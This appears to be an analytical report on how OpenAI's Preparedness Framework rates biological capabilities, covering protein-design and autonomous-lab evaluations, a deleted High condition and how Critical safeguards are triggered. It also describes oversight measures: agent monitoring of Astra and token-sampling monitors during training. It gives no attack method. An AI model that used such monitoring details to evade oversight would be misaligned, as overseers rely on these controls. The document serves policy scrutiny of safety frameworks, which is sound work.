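OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's latest models matched or beat specialized biology models on most protein tasks, including ranking how mutations affect stability and binding. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, although specialized models helped supply sequences and select candidates. These results are consistent with the low scores on the Critical tests, because specialized models may miss those thresholds too. On shell packaging, a simple method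 based on one specialized model scores only 0.288. A model can therefore be useful for real design work while remaining below every threshold OpenAI has set.

### Can a model do the work alone?

The other Critical condition is met if a model connected to equipment completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's four Critical tests for GPT-6 Astra all concerned design, so none measured this ability directly. SecureBio tested some of the computer work involved. A helpful-only version of Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

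Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once a run had started. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced.

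thezvi reported that Sequitur found large improvements, unlike OpenAI's own tests. However, OpenAI had no indicative threshold for this test, so no score could have signaled that the model was approaching Critical. The simulation also leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, since software can only reproduce the failures its designers thought of.

A real experiment with an older model gives some idea of what remains. In a six-month project reported in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make a harmless protein more cheaply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says that GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram.

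People still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they also chose the problem and set the limits of the experiment. The biggest improvement came in the round when GPT-5 gained internet access and data analysis tools, but the team switched to better DNA and cell extracts at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

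The Ginkgo work covers one stage of a longer process, and no part of it was dangerous. It also raises a question about the definition of Critical, because Version 2 doesn't say whether loading a tray of reagents counts as human intervention. If it does, a model might stay below Critical for years because of limits in robotics, however good its planning becomes. If it doesn't, OpenAI needs to say how much human help a model can receive and still be considered to act alone.

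### The missing level between High and Critical

Under a condition OpenAI has since deleted, a model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop even a weak novel threat. No recent result clearly meets that condition, but several involve the kind of capability it covered.

In 2025, for example, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard cloning procedure on a harmless system, and GPT-5 introduced a novel mechanism. Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, Nikolai Eroshenko, had been unsure whether the model would do more than draw on published research, but he said it "went meaningfully beyond that" (Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025)). GPT-6.2 also gave specialists something new with its protein designs.

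A better cloning method and a protein that binds to a target are not threats, but the beta would have required OpenAI to ask whether the same creativity could produce a new weapon, even a weak one. The two experts' verdict on GPT-6.2 suggests that it could not. But if OpenAI applied the precaution it uses for novices and treated a model as High unless it could rule High out, a short exercise with open-ended prompts would be weak grounds for an exception.

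Restoring the deleted condition wouldn't change the rating of a model that is already High because of the help it could give novices. In that narrow sense, the deletion has made no difference since July 2025.

OpenAI has left open the possibility that laboratory studies will show Astra doesn't deserve its High rating for helping novices. In a 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave novices little or no measurable help with the full sequence of tasks, and a similar result for Astra might lead OpenAI to withdraw the rating. Astra would then fall below High, unless it was Critical, however much it helped experts with new threats. Under the 2023 beta, such help could have kept it at High.

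The deletion also matters for the GPT-Rosalind models, which OpenAI offers only to approved organizations, with that restriction as the main safeguard. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. Restricting access is a sensible defense against novices, but the people with access are experts, whom the deleted condition covered. OpenAI does train the models to refuse requests that would enable weapons, monitors for misuse, and requires customers to guard against insiders. The beta would also have required OpenAI to judge whether those measures brought the risk of experts creating novel threats down to Medium, a judgment that version 2's High threshold doesn't require.

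The published indicative thresholds partly make up for the lack of a level between High and Critical, because they show how far Astra was from each threshold. But OpenAI can replace the tests or change the thresholds from one model to the next, which makes trends hard to follow.

### What a Critical rating would require

If a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, so OpenAI would have to write one. The halt could be short, because under the strict wording it ends once OpenAI specifies the safeguards. Another passage is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

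The extra safeguards apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as to those that have reached it. The forecast condition may already be relevant, because OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6.2 card that it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" and was developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. thezvi took the passage to be about biology, which seems likely because GPT-6.2 had already crossed the cybersecurity threshold. However, saying that it is preparing for Critical is a weaker statement than forecasting that a particular model will reach it.

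OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its handling of cybersecurity gives reason to doubt that expectation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It tightened its security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It released Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating, still using version 2's definition.

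OpenAI can argue that it complied with the rule on halting, because it specified new controls when it announced the problem. It had expected to make an update first, but did not do so in time. OpenAI could similarly end up writing the Critical safeguards for a biological model in the weeks when it needs them. Some of the cybersecurity measures would carry over, such as encrypting the model's weights against theft. Isolating a model from the internet would do less to stop an insider who asks it for a pathogen design.

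### The rewrite of the framework

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI's reason was that most of the document dates from December 2023 and the document no longer fits the systems the company is building. That date is only partly right for the biological definitions. The Critical condition on novel threats has hardly changed since 2023, but the High definition dates from April 2025.

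The concrete measures OpenAI announced with the rewrite were for controlling models during training. It began requiring monitoring that samples every token (the small units of text a model produces) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring uses about 20% extra computing. OpenAI mentioned no change to the biological thresholds.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the new text. Its ratings for GPT-Rosalind-6 in October and GPT-6.2 in November still place models at High or Critical, and the GPT-6.2 card keeps version 2's three tracked categories. OpenAI could have issued these ratings under version 2 or under a replacement that kept its structure. The ratings do not indicate that OpenAI has changed who counts as a novice, restored novel threats to High, or defined how much human help a Critical model may receive.
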